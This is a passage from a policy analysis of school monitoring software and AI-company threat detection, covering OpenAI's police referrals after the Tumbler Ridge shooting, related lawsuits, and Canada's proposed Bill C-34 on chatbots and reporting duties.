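pupils, followed for a year. Suppose that 10 pupils in 100,000 die by suicide each year and that monitoring prevents a fifth of those deaths. Each group then needs about 3.5 million pupils. If the researchers instead counted hospital visits for self-harm, and 300 pupils in 100,000 had one each year, about 118,000 per group would do. The real numbers would be higher because pupils in the same district resemble each other.

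Such a trial would have to be large, but it is possible. Bark, another vendor, covered more than 5 million children in over 2,600 districts, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, which used the company's data. The trial should also count wrongful discipline, police contact and involuntary examinations, since a program could prevent some deaths and still do harm that a better one would avoid.

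### Whether pupils write less freely

Many pupils say monitoring makes them hold back. In a 2021 survey, 60% said they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew someone was monitoring them (THE Journal, *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression*, 2021). In 2022, about half agreed with a similar statement, and about 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for (Education Week, 2022). Among pupils with a learning difference or physical disability, more than 60% were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts.

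Reiland's daughter Zoe stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A boy told his parent that he was afraid to type anything after his search for a research project wrongly triggered a suicide alert.

This evidence comes from pupils' own accounts of their behavior. Schools also want some of this caution, such as when a pupil thinks twice before sending an insult. A stronger study would compare what pupils write and search for before and after their school turns monitoring on, with similar schools as a control. Still, the surveys and interviews agree, and the effect could defeat the software's main purpose. If a pupil stops writing about suicide on a school account, the software no longer flags them, but they are no safer. In 2023, four in ten pupils said they used workarounds to avoid filters and monitoring.

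### Lawsuits and conversations with chatbots

Nine current and former pupils, many of them student journalists, sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. According to FindLaw, they argue that Gaggle violated their rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches, and broke a Kansas law on student publications. They soon accused a principal of forbidding the school newspaper to report on the case, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025).

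The district then asked the judge to dismiss the suit, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring. Someone on the plaintiffs' side told Cuyler Dunn (2026), in *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment*, that the surveillance had continued under a different name.

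The pupils' clearest victory so far concerns public records. In 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the Lawrence school district had not acted in good faith when it failed to answer their records requests on time, and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees and costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*). The lawsuit was still going on at the end of September (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The ruling makes it more expensive for a district to hide how its software performs, but it does not settle whether the monitoring is lawful.

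Another case, *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, concerns a school's power to punish a pupil over an email draft written off campus. Joshua Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, treats it as a sign of how far surveillance of pupils' speech now reaches. A draft is an unusual thing to punish because the writer may never send it. At a Florida school, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it, but the software had already picked it up. Staff or police removed them within about five minutes, according to a pupil who spoke to the AP.

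The same software now monitors pupils' conversations with chatbots. The Vancouver files included excerpts from role-play sessions with AI chatbots. Such conversations may reveal more than a search history, because a chatbot asks questions and a lonely teenager may answer them at length.

Some schools also provide a chatbot with built-in monitoring. One of these, Alongside, screens everything pupils type for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* says that when the chatbot detects such signs, it first asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a serious problem, the chatbot suggests a crisis line, helps to write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. Unlike the girl in Tennessee, pupils who use Alongside have a chance to explain a joke or an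 essay before the school hears of it.

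## ChatGPT's detection of violent threats and its reports to police

OpenAI often knows little about a ChatGPT user beyond the account details and what the person has typed, whereas a school that gets an alert from Gaggle usually knows the pupil and can ask what a message meant. If OpenAI's staff find what looks like a plan to kill someone, they have to decide with this limited information whether to report the user to the police. In June 2025 they decided not to report a Canadian user who killed eight people the following February. The company now reports users more readily, and its reports have led to arrests in the United States and Brazil.

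### How OpenAI finds and reviews threats

On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. An OpenAI investigator later found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the explosion. OpenAI then created an internal alert channel called AutoInvestigator, according to a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *When chatbots are used to plan violence*. An automated system assesses what users do and alerts staff when someone seems to be moving toward violence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

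OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement from April, describes the whole process:

1. Automated tools examine what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, hash matching, blocklists (lists of prohibited items) and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time.
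3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, finds that the user broke the rules, or passes the case on for closer examination.
4. If the user has committed a bannable offense, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. A small number of cases that suggest serious harm go to an in-depth investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria.
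6. If the conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Hash matching cannot recognize a threat someone has just typed, so finding new threats depends mostly on the classifiers and reasoning models. A reasoning model should be better than a list of keywords at telling a thriller from a murder plan, because it can consider the rest of the conversation. But OpenAI could easily set it to detect other things, as it could with any classifier built on a language model, so only company policy limits what it is used to find.

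The review also covers more of the account than a single message. OpenAI has a good reason for this, since a remark that seems harmless alone may look different after weeks of similar remarks. The company has developed "safety summaries", notes on the safety-relevant context of a user's chats, to help ChatGPT respond. In OpenAI's tests, they improved responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small error matters little if it only makes ChatGPT more cautious in its next answer, but it would matter much more if a reviewer or a police officer relied on the same summary.

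The policy statement does not give a retention period for flagged conversations or list the structured criteria. OpenAI evidently keeps some material for months after closing an account, because in February 2026 it could still tell the Canadian police about one it had closed eight months earlier.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a small community in northern British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report her to the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

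Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, an officer confirmed to Global News. It discovered the second account after her name became public and shared that with the police too.

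Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on February 24. Two days later, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had since made its criteria for police reports more flexible, and that it would report the June 2025 account if it found the account today. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated system.

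Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the community in April for not alerting the police.

### The lawsuits and what remains unproved

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl sued on March 9. In late April, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California, where the company is based. Their law firm said they chose California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI* (2026). Thirty more people who were at the school during the shooting sued in September.

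British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. It claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits, including one from the school district.

The plaintiffs' main allegation is that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' American law firm, Edelson, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to tell the police.

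The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations plays no part in their decisions.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun rules. It also argued that most of the evidence was there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was in California.

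On November 18 OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss all the lawsuits. It argued mainly that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had relied on a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

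OpenAI's answer fits the wording of the rule, but Stacey's comparison has some merit. Therapists have to warn others partly because patients tell them things that nobody else hears, and people confide in ChatGPT in much the same way. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge what they mean, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI works from a transcript. Kyla Lee, a Canadian lawyer, calls British Columbia's suit a years-long bet on an untested duty of care and would rather see the province pass a reporting law.

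The most important evidence is still secret because OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the chats and is trying to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed. If she described a plan to attack a school, the decision in June 2025 was a serious failure even without hindsight. If she wrote about guns and killing in general terms, her account may have looked like many others whose owners never hurt anyone. Even if the reviewers asked for a referral, the plaintiffs would still have to persuade a court that the police could have prevented an attack eight months later.

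### How the rule for police reports changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) set out the company's rule in August 2025, two months after it had closed Van Rootselaar's account. O'Leary's letter and the April 2026 policy statement contain the looser rule.

| | August 2025 | February and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies a report | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
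| What OpenAI then does | "May refer" the case | Notifies the police |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | The user need not discuss them |
| Who judges the case | A small team trained on the usage policies | Reviewers and investigators, with mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases |
| Self-harm | Not reported to the police, "currently" | Not given as a reason for a report |

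The third row shows the main change. A user who writes about wanting to kill people but names no victim, weapon or date could previously fall short of the threshold but may now meet it. Some real attackers will be this vague, but so are many people who are angry, ill or writing fiction, so the new rule should catch more plots but also produce more false reports.

The word "imminent" has stayed in the rule, but OpenAI seems to read it more broadly. OpenAI now says it would have reported the account in June, though the attack came eight months after the ban, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI may mean that the risk seemed immediate at the time. Still, it now applies the word to an account it once excluded. This comes close to what Koops calls an imperceptibly transformative change, except that OpenAI told the Canadian government and the public that its criteria had become more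 flexible.

The law also partly explains the wording. American technology companies generally may not reveal private messages without a judge's permission. One exception covers emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury. The further a case is from such an emergency, the harder it is for OpenAI to rely on that exception.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", which suggests that it began revising the criteria before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force when it happened, OpenAI either did not apply them to accounts it had banned earlier or overlooked this one. Reviewing old bans might have led the police to Van Rootselaar in time. It would also mean that people whom reviewers had decided not to report could come under suspicion again each time OpenAI changed its rules, for as long as it kept their chats.

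In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not send self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Its April statement still describes police reports only for harm to others, but does not repeat the promise not to report self-harm. No law stops OpenAI from changing its policy on self-harm in an emergency, so users depend on the company's word, as Singaporeans depended on a minister's before February 2021. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, OpenAI had already announced an exception for users it believes to be minors. It would try to reach their parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

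### Telling a friend instead of the police

For adults at risk of suicide, OpenAI added a different recipient. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes an optional feature that works like this:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.
2. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person. It also encourages the user to make contact first and suggests how to begin.
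3. Trained reviewers look at the case, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its goal.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

Alerting a trusted contact adds a recipient, which is one of the five ways a monitoring system can widen, but with much better safeguards than a police report. The user chooses the recipient in advance, is told beforehand that an alert may go out, and keeps the conversation private. In the American schools, by contrast, alerts about self-harm went to adults whom the pupils had not chosen, and some of those alerts outed them. A trusted contact can still misread the alert or overreact, and OpenAI admits that a notification may not reflect exactly what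 the user is going through.

The feature cannot replace police reports about violence, since a person planning a murder has little reason to sign up for it. It also doesn't help people who have nobody to name, who may be at particular risk. But it shows that a company can act on a flag without handing over a transcript.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced two more measures that don't involve reporting users to police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. A horror writer flagged by mistake would lose a chat rather than be confronted by armed police. But someone who is planning an attack could move to another chatbot, where nobody has seen the earlier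 messages.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It disclosed the figure on October 30 and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries and agencies received the reports, how many concerned a specific victim, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

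Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser rule increased reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told The New York Times that the team then reported mainly child abuse material, which suggests the increase was large.

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day, or about one for every 4 million weekly users if ChatGPT still had 800 million. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent an average of about 300 times as many child-safety reports per quarter. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the same six months, so in urgent cases the company now contacts the authorities more often than they contact it.

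Referrals are rare enough, at one for every 4 million users, that investigators could study each case carefully. But the tools examine everyone's conversations to find those 200 people, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many conversations its employees read in the process.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026. It will describe how OpenAI detects and investigates violence, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". As Rijo points out, the company has not said which numbers it will publish, nor has it committed to a breakdown by country or a count of banned accounts. It could therefore keep its promise by publishing a selection of successful cases.

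### What happened to three people whom AI companies reported

A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in South Palm Beach, Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and that if he could not have her, nobody could. He also listed places where she spent time. OpenAI's report brought him to the attention of federal law enforcement, according to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. He received eight years' probation, including two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, which cites the Palm Beach Post.

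Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports reporting. The man had named a victim and a deadline and knew where to find her, so the case would probably have met even the older, stricter criteria. If OpenAI had only closed his account, she would have had no warning.

In the second case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. State police arrested him in June 2026. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reported that he was accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. He had allegedly discussed this and attacks on police officers with ChatGPT over two months. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy.

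His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo's account of the case comes from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC, so the details should be treated with some caution. If the lawyer is right, the omission is serious. The replies could show that the user and ChatGPT were writing a story. They could also show that ChatGPT had encouraged him, which would not clear him but might affect his sentence. Marple says that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect badly on its product. A company that reports its users therefore has an interest in which side of the conversation the police see. Requiring it to send the complete exchange would solve most of this problem, but would give the police more data.

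In the Brazilian case, at least three public bodies in two countries handled the man's messages, and OpenAI's rules on access and retention do not bind any of them.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on the local station WINK News, describes the case of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. The woman was charged with making a written threat of violence, a serious felony in Florida. These steps are much the same as OpenAI's, but a single case cannot show how often Anthropic reports users or what threshold it uses.

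The sheriff said the woman had admitted using Claude like a diary. That doesn't prove she was harmless, since people have written real plans in diaries. But a written threat usually harms people by frightening those who receive it, and the sheriff's office received these words only because Anthropic passed them on. The company may well have been right to ask the police to check on her, but a court could still reasonably decide that typing the words to a chatbot should not itself be a felony.

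### Attacks prevented and people wrongly reported

OpenAI's critics and defenders mostly agree that it should report a user who names a victim and a date, but they disagree about uncertain cases and who should judge them. Marple thinks the police, rather than company employees, should decide whether a threat is credible. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's head of information security, also favors acting on threats that may turn out to be empty, since a company cannot know what is happening "behind the keyboard". But he wants experienced investigators to look into the user first, and several members of his team have worked in law enforcement.

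OpenAI has argued that reporting users too readily also does harm. It told the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. Mike German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, warns that the police can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable. Receiving many weak reports could make them slower to act on a strong one.

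Both sides could be right, depending on how many of the reported people would really have attacked someone. Suppose that OpenAI makes *r* referrals, that a share *q* of them concern people who would otherwise have carried out an attack, and that the police stop a share *e* of those attacks. The referrals then prevent *rqe* attacks and send the police to *r*(1 − *q*) people who would not have attacked anyone. With 200 referrals and police who stop half the attacks, the results are:

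| Share who would have attacked | Attacks prevented | People reported who would not have attacked | Such people per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 180 | 18 |
| 1% | 1 | 198 | 198 |

Most people would accept the first row, and many would accept the second if the attacks were murders and most of the visits were short and polite. The third row is much harder to judge. Preventing one school shooting might justify 198 unnecessary visits, but not if dozens of them ended in a psychiatric detention or 54 days in jail. Some people in the third column, though, may have committed a crime by making a threat, and others may have needed help.

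Arrests and convictions cannot be used to estimate *q*. The woman in Bonita Springs is accused of writing a threat, so a conviction would establish what she wrote, not whether she would have acted. The same is true of the analyst's sentence. OpenAI supports its claim about disrupting plots with links to news reports on the Brazilian case and on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Two cases out of more than 200 are very weak evidence about the rest, especially since the company chose them.

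The system may also miss dangerous people because a human reviewer clears them. A woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe says the company closed her stalker's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. She says a human reviewer restored it the next day, although one conversation was titled "Violence list expansion" and the chats named people he was targeting. According to her, OpenAI called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing to restrict him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that he was later charged with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. If her allegations are true, the reviewer overturned a correct decision by the classifier.

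The lawsuits will probably push OpenAI to report more people. A missed attack has already led to 41 lawsuits and a public apology from OpenAI's chief executive, while someone the company wrongly reports may never learn why the police came. The main reason against reporting more people is the loss of users' trust. As with school monitoring, people may stop writing about what troubles them, and ChatGPT would then have fewer chances to talk anyone out of violence.

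Four sets of numbers would go a long way toward settling the argument:

- how many conversations the tools flagged, how many employees read, and how many ended in a dismissal, a ban or a referral
- what the police did after each referral, and whether they found a weapon, a purchase or some other preparation outside the chat
- how many referred people suffered detention or another serious consequence without charges or any sign of a plan
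- how many people who carried out attacks had used ChatGPT to discuss them, and at which stage the system missed them

Preparation outside the chat is the most useful of these because it comes closest to measuring *q*. Someone who has bought ammunition and visited the victim's street is more likely to have meant what they typed. OpenAI would need the police to report back. Some forces would refuse while a case was open, but even partial answers on 200 cases would be far more informative than two news links.

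An outside panel could also check the dismissals. If it read 3,000 randomly chosen dismissed cases and found no credible threats, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 dismissed cases involved one. That would still allow for up to 100 missed threats in every 100,000 dismissals, so the panel would need a larger sample to rule out rare but serious misses. The review would also give more strangers access to private conversations, although OpenAI could remove names and would not have to share the files with the police.

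The effect of the referrals themselves is harder to measure. Researchers could compare how many users who scored just above and just below the referral threshold later committed violence. With only a few hundred referrals a quarter, this would take years to produce a clear result. It would also extend the monitoring, because researchers would have to check police records for people OpenAI had decided not to report.

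## Canada's proposed law on chatbots and the duty to report

OpenAI wrote its own rule for reporting users to the police and could loosen it without anyone's approval. Canada's government wants a regulator to have some influence over such rules. On June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it introduced a bill to regulate large social networks and chatbots. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), whose short title is the Safe Social Media Act, would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it.

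As introduced, the bill does not require any company to report a user to the police. The Commission would publish guidelines on when companies should do so, and a minister would later have to recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. It is less clear whether the bill requires monitoring.

### What chatbot companies would have to do

The bill covers chatbots that are open to the public in Canada and can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy. That probably includes ChatGPT, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how it is marketed. The cabinet would set the number of users above which the law applies, and could extend it to a smaller chatbot that poses a significant risk.

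The "duty to act responsibly" sounds open-ended, but the bill lists what it consists of. A company would have to:

- reduce the risk that its chatbot produces harmful content, a term that covers seven categories, including incitement to violence and CSAM
- make the chatbot interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available at that moment
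- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into emotional attachment, or encourages suicide or violence
- let users flag failures and give them a person to contact
- take any further measures against these risks that the Commission requires by regulation

The Commission could summon witnesses, demand documents, send inspectors and order a company to change its practices. The maximum penalty for a violation would be C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. For disobeying an order, the maximum would rise to C$20 million or 5%. A company would have a defense if it had exercised due diligence.

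### Whether the bill compels monitoring

Under section 12, companies do not have to search their services proactively for harmful content. The one exception is that regulations may require them to use technology to stop people from uploading CSAM, which could mean photo matching. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, thinks the bill "starts in the right place" but moves back toward proactive monitoring with this exception.

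The crisis rule goes further than the exception because it cannot work unless software assesses every message. A chatbot can interrupt a user who talks of killing someone only if it detects the remark. Section 12 does not remove the need for this assessment, because it covers only harmful content, and the definition of harmful content excludes a user's own suicidal thoughts.

How much surveillance this creates depends on how a company complies. The language model that writes the answers could recognize the remark, give the user a crisis line and keep no separate record, which would give the company no new ability to search its users. Or the company could run a separate classifier, save every flagged conversation and have employees read them. The bill permits both, but section 25 makes the second more attractive because it requires companies to keep all records needed to determine whether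 they are complying. A saved conversation is the easiest proof that the chatbot interrupted when it should have.

The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot. The two cases differ because the chatbot company's own product writes half of the conversation. Even so, the duties would apply to what many users regard as their most private writing.

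Section 52 leaves the most room for expansion because it lets the Commission require companies to take further measures when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or violent intent. Those measures might include human review, an alert to a relative or a police report. A court might well reject a requirement to report users to the police, because the bill leaves compulsory reporting to a later review. The Commission must consult Canada's Privacy Commissioner before it issues guidelines on police reports, but the bill does not require it to do so before making regulations under section 52. It would have to publish draft regulations and invite comments.

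The crisis rule in section 51 requires the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, but it does not require the company to send the conversation anywhere. Some critics nonetheless read it as a way for conversations to reach the police. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece posted by a Canadian legal advocacy group, presumes that the RCMP could count as a crisis service and that chatbots would refer conversations to it.

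### When companies should tell the police

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

This is a low threshold. In Canadian criminal law, reasonable suspicion requires only a possibility, not the probability needed for reasonable belief. Here, a company needs only to suspect a risk, even if the danger isn't imminent and no victim can be identified. Taken literally, the phrase would cover a great many users who are merely angry or drunk. The guidelines can be much narrower, because the Commission must decide which of those circumstances justify a report.

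A company that ignored the guidelines would not break the law, and the Commission could not fine it for that. But it would have to publish a digital safety plan with its criteria for reports to police, the number of reports and the police forces that received them. That is more than OpenAI disclosed about its 200 referrals. The Commission would also learn the circumstances of each report, but the public would not.

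The plan has gaps. A company would not have to count the conversations its employees read, the false alarms its software raised or the harmless people it reported, although the Commission could require these counts by regulation. A company could also leave confidential technical information out of the public version, and some might try to keep their criteria secret that way.

### Limits on keeping and reusing conversations

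Under the bill, a company that checks users' ages may use the information only for that purpose and must destroy it afterward. The bill doesn't give flagged chats the same protection.

Social networks that take down violent or terrorist posts would have to preserve them for a year and then, in most cases, destroy them. Chatbot companies would not have to do either. The bill would not prevent a company from storing a flagged conversation for ten years and training new classifiers on it, though Canada's general privacy law would still apply.

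The Commission's inspectors could also demand users' conversations without a warrant if they considered them necessary to check compliance. The Commission would have to keep these conversations confidential if the company had agreed with the user to do so, but it could still disclose them in the public interest. An official who unlawfully disclosed a confidential chat would face a fine of up to C$5,000 for a first offense, whereas misuse of contact-tracing data in Singapore carried up to two years in prison. Outside researchers could obtain some company data but not the conversations.

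### The bill in Parliament and the Charter

The House of Commons debated the bill in October, and its heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Howardalaw's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of testimony remained as of December 5 and that the committee was due to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority and can reject any amendment. The Senate would still have to pass the bill.

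Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hateful content. The rules on chatbots and the police may therefore pass with little scrutiny, although they could affect many more conversations. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, a friendlier critic quoted in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), also thinks the bill's effect depends on the details.

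Jacob Mantle, a Conservative member, cited a government estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue rules or guidance. If the bill passed in the spring of 2027, the police guidelines would probably not appear before 2028. The review of compulsory reporting is due within three years of that section taking effect. The minister has up to a year after completing the review to report to Parliament, so Parliament might not see a recommendation until 2031.

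The terms of that review favor requiring companies to report. The minister must consult the RCMP and analyze how well companies' measures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police. The bill does not require the minister to consult the Privacy Commissioner or count how many harmless people companies reported.

The government has also published an analysis of how the bill affects rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on October 19, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the main rights engaged. It says that a law authorizing a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. The analysis is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional. Geist, in *Making the Case Against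 Its Own Bill* (2026), finds the analysis's defense of the under-16 ban weak because it cites no evidence, case law or foreign comparisons.

The Charter's search protection restrains the state, so it does not directly limit what OpenAI reads on its own initiative. It does apply to the Commission's inspectors, though courts usually give regulators more latitude to search than the police. It may also limit what the police can do with a report. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police needed a warrant to search a teacher's work laptop even though the school board had lawfully handed it over. The police may therefore lack the right to read a conversation even when the company has that right.

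### The case for a duty and the therapist's example

The simplest argument for compulsory reporting is that companies should not decide alone when to report a user to the police. Each company now sets its own threshold for reporting, can change it at any time and has a commercial interest in the result. A statute would set one threshold for all companies after a public debate. Managers could no longer weigh a call to the police against the bad publicity it might bring. The B.C. government, which is suing OpenAI over the shooting, called the bill a promising step. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said that self-regulation by platforms "is not keeping people safe".

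A common threshold would let a regulator or a court judge reviewers' decisions by the same standard. Two reviewers could still reach different decisions, because they can interpret the same transcript differently.

Supporters can also point to a case from psychotherapy. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

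In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A California statute later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

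Canada's Supreme Court was more cautious in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It allowed a psychiatrist to reveal an accused man's plan to kill women, although the man had told him in confidence while preparing his defense. The court looked for a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. It did not decide whether the psychiatrist had a duty to reveal the plan.

The argument from therapists to chatbots goes roughly like this:

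1. A person confides a plan to kill someone.
2. The listener may be the only one who knows.
3. Speaking up could save a life, and a life matters more than a confidence.
4. The listener must therefore act, whether it is a therapist or a company.

The weak point is the first step, establishing that the person has confided a real plan. A therapist who knows the patient can judge this better than a company's reviewers, who have only a transcript and no professional standards to apply. The company also makes this judgment about hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's few dozen patients.

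*Tarasoff* also gives limited support to a duty to call the police. The psychologist told the police, but that was not enough to protect the victim. The ruling requires a therapist to protect the victim, and a company can rarely do that when it doesn't know who the victim is.

A duty to warn may not save lives on balance. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states as they adopted different versions of the rule. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, he estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. One study of state-level rates cannot settle the matter, since many other things affect homicide. But chatbot users could similarly hide their intentions, and companies could ban troubled users instead of trying to calm them.

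### How liability changes what companies read

Liability can make companies monitor more or less, depending on what triggers it. If a company is liable only for failing to report threats it knew of, it can protect itself by not looking for threats. American law on CSAM leaves this option open, since companies must report what they find but need not search. If a company is also liable for threats it should have known of, it is safest when it reads as much as possible. The duty in *Tarasoff* partly follows this second standard.

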